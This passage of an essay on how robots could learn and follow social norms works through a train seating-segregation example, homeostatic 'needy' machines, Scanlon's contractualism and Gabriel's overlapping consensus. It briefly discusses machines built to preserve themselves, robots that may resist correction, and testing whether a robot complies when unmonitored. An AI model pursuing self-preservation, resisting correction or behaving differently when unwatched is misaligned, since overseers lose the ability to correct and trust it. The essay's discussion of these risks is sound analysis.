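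*Enaction for QBists* (2024) describes an enactivist view of gesture, in which people use gestures and words to regulate their interaction and work out new meanings as they go. On this view, the meaning of the step back in the corridor would depend partly on what the robot does next, so a classifier that labels each step back "disapproval" can't capture it.

Some researchers have responded by trying to build machines with needs. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues and propose that it should aim to preserve itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps conditions inside the body within the range that life requires. They suggest that a machine with a similar process might come to care about what it does.

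Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a simple version of this idea in a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the program checked whether the change would make the network more accurate on recent images, and accepted it only if it did. The researchers also varied how often they swapped the labels of pairs of digits. When the labels never changed, this "needy" network did slightly worse than one with a constant learning rate. When they changed after every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the needy network continued to improve.

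This shows that a network benefits from adjusting its learning rate in a changing environment, but it is weak evidence that the network benefits from having needs. In the published pseudocode, the change depends on the network's classification of the digit, not on the correct label, so a mistake can't harm the network directly. The researchers also didn't compare their method with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate.

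Researchers also dispute whether any such machine would really have something at stake. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) argues that even a simulated body can be precarious if each encounter has lasting effects on what the agent can do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness depends on being alive, while *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) objects that the processes he appeals to could run on other materials.

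The prejudiced passengers are alive and have plenty at stake, but their norms are still wrong, so having needs doesn't make someone's norms right. An account based on self-preservation also has to explain why an agent should care about anyone else.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes how an embodied agent could come to care for others. An agent that can be damaged or destroyed has reason to keep as many future options open as possible. Other agents can widen those options, so protecting them becomes useful. And since an agent never controls even its own body perfectly, it may stop distinguishing sharply between itself and reliable partners, and come to look after them as it looks after itself. The paper presents this as a framework to test in simulations and reports no experiment showing that it works.

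Even if it did work, a robot would care most about the people it depends on and coordinates with easily. On the train, these might well be the majority. If the minority made up 5% of passengers and had no say over the robot's maintenance, excluding them would hardly affect its future. Man and colleagues also raise the general worry about self-preserving robots, and mention empathy as a possible solution. Empathy would help if the robot extended it to everyone, but people's empathy often favours their own group, and a robot that learned from these passengers might acquire the same bias.

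### What people can justify to each other

The clearest objection to the seating pattern comes from the person it isolates. T. M. Scanlon made such objections central to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by someone looking for principles that everyone could accept. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any individual has to it with the strongest anyone has to the alternatives.

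Scanlon's test gives a different answer from adding up satisfaction. Suppose avoiding the seat makes each of 30 passengers 1 point more comfortable, and humiliation makes the person they avoid 20 points worse off. The total is 30 − 20 = +10, so a robot that maximised it would keep the passengers apart. Scanlon's test instead compares individual objections. The avoided person's objection to the pattern is worth 20, and no passenger's objection to ending it is worth more than 1. The pattern is therefore wrong, and would still be wrong with 3,000 passengers.

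Critics object that the word "reasonably" makes the theory circular. If people can reasonably reject segregation only because it is already wrong, then it isn't wrong because they can reject it. Scanlon's defenders reply that the grounds for rejection are burdens on individuals, such as humiliation or having to stand, and that we can describe these without calling anything wrong. We still have to judge which burdens matter more, and a prejudiced passenger might claim that sitting next to a member of the minority is a heavy burden. The theory needs a reason to discount that claim, presumably that people can't expect others to bear a lower status for the sake of their own comfort.

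On this account, a frown suggests that somebody may object, but doesn't show whether the objection is a good one. The robot would have to find out why the person frowned, which usually means asking. It would also have to ask people who, like the reserved office workers, may have strong objections but show little.

Gabriel points out that how developers build a system may limit which moral theories it can follow. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it fits theories that add up benefits much better than theories of rights, which rule out certain acts whatever the total. Theories like Scanlon's require the system to understand reasons and test them hypothetically, which Gabriel thought in 2020 was well beyond most artificial agents. Current language models can easily write out the objections on each side of the seating case, but that doesn't show that a robot built on one would act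 on those objections while 30 people glared at it.

### Knowing, complying and caring

A robot can know a norm, comply with it, or care about what it protects. On a train where people are expected to give up their seats to frail passengers, a robot that only knows the norm can state it but ignores it. A robot that complies clears a seat whenever the norm requires it, perhaps only because the company checks its recordings. A robot that cares about a frail passenger's comfort also slows down when he has trouble keeping up, although nobody has taught it a norm about that.

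People, too, can know or follow a norm without valuing it. Hume remarked that knowing what virtue is differs from wanting to act on it. Bicchieri describes people who conform to a norm they do not value, often because they fear sanctions.

Knowing a norm is not enough for alignment, since a skilled con artist knows the norms of trust. Compliance is enough for much ordinary work, and developers can test it, for example by checking whether the robot still clears the seat when it has no reason to think anyone is monitoring it. But compliance fails when no norm covers the situation, when norms conflict, or when the norm is bad, as with the seating pattern, which a perfectly compliant robot would enforce.

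Caring about the norm itself would make this worse, because the robot would then defend the pattern against passengers who tried to change it. The robot would have to care about the people affected instead. For a machine, this might mean only that it gives weight to their interests when it makes choices, even when no one would reward or punish it. Enactivists would deny that this is real caring, but it could be enough to stop the robot from isolating anyone.

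A robot that acts on its own view of people's interests can also be wrong about them, and may resist correction. This may be one reason OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, while Anthropic puts more trust in cultivated judgement. On the train, a cautious compromise would be for the robot to follow ordinary norms, refuse to take part in a short list of serious wrongs, and ask a person when it suspects a norm is harming someone.

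### Whose norms count

Even if the robot cares about everyone, groups of passengers may want different things from it. Differences in convention are fairly easy to handle. If people bow in one country and shake hands in another, the robot can do what the locals do, because neither greeting is better and the point is to match other people. Norms about distance or noise are harder, since making one group comfortable can make another uncomfortable. Learning each group's values separately, as in the study of altruism in a cooking game, doesn't settle what the robot should do when both groups are in the same carriage.

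Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people can accept for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. He thinks that looking for the one true moral theory wouldn't solve the problem, because reasonable people would still disagree about it, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on those who weren't convinced. Human rights are a promising example of an overlapping consensus. Some people support them because they consider human life sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare, and there are justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

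Gabriel doesn't think local agreement is always enough. When a practice is oppressive, he thinks developers may have to build limits into a technology even if most people in a society support the practice. This would rule out the seating pattern however many passengers approved of it. But human rights are much less helpful with everyday norms. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. Human rights also apply mainly to how states treat individuals, so it isn't clear what they require of a robot on a train.

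Gabriel also considers two fairer ways of choosing principles. People could choose as if they didn't know which group they belonged to, or a voting procedure could combine their views. The first method would count against the seating pattern, since nobody would want to risk being the person everyone avoids. Voting works better for questions like how loudly the robot should speak. But a group that loses every vote has good reason to reject the procedure, so some protections have to be in place before anyone votes.

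The railway company could therefore let passengers on each line decide how loudly the robot speaks, but forbid it to seat people by ethnicity on any line. To enforce the ban, the company would have to compare where the robot seats members of different groups, and ask the people sitting alone whether they want to. Deleting ethnicity from the robot's data would not be enough, because the robot could learn the same pattern from clothing, language or the station where people board.
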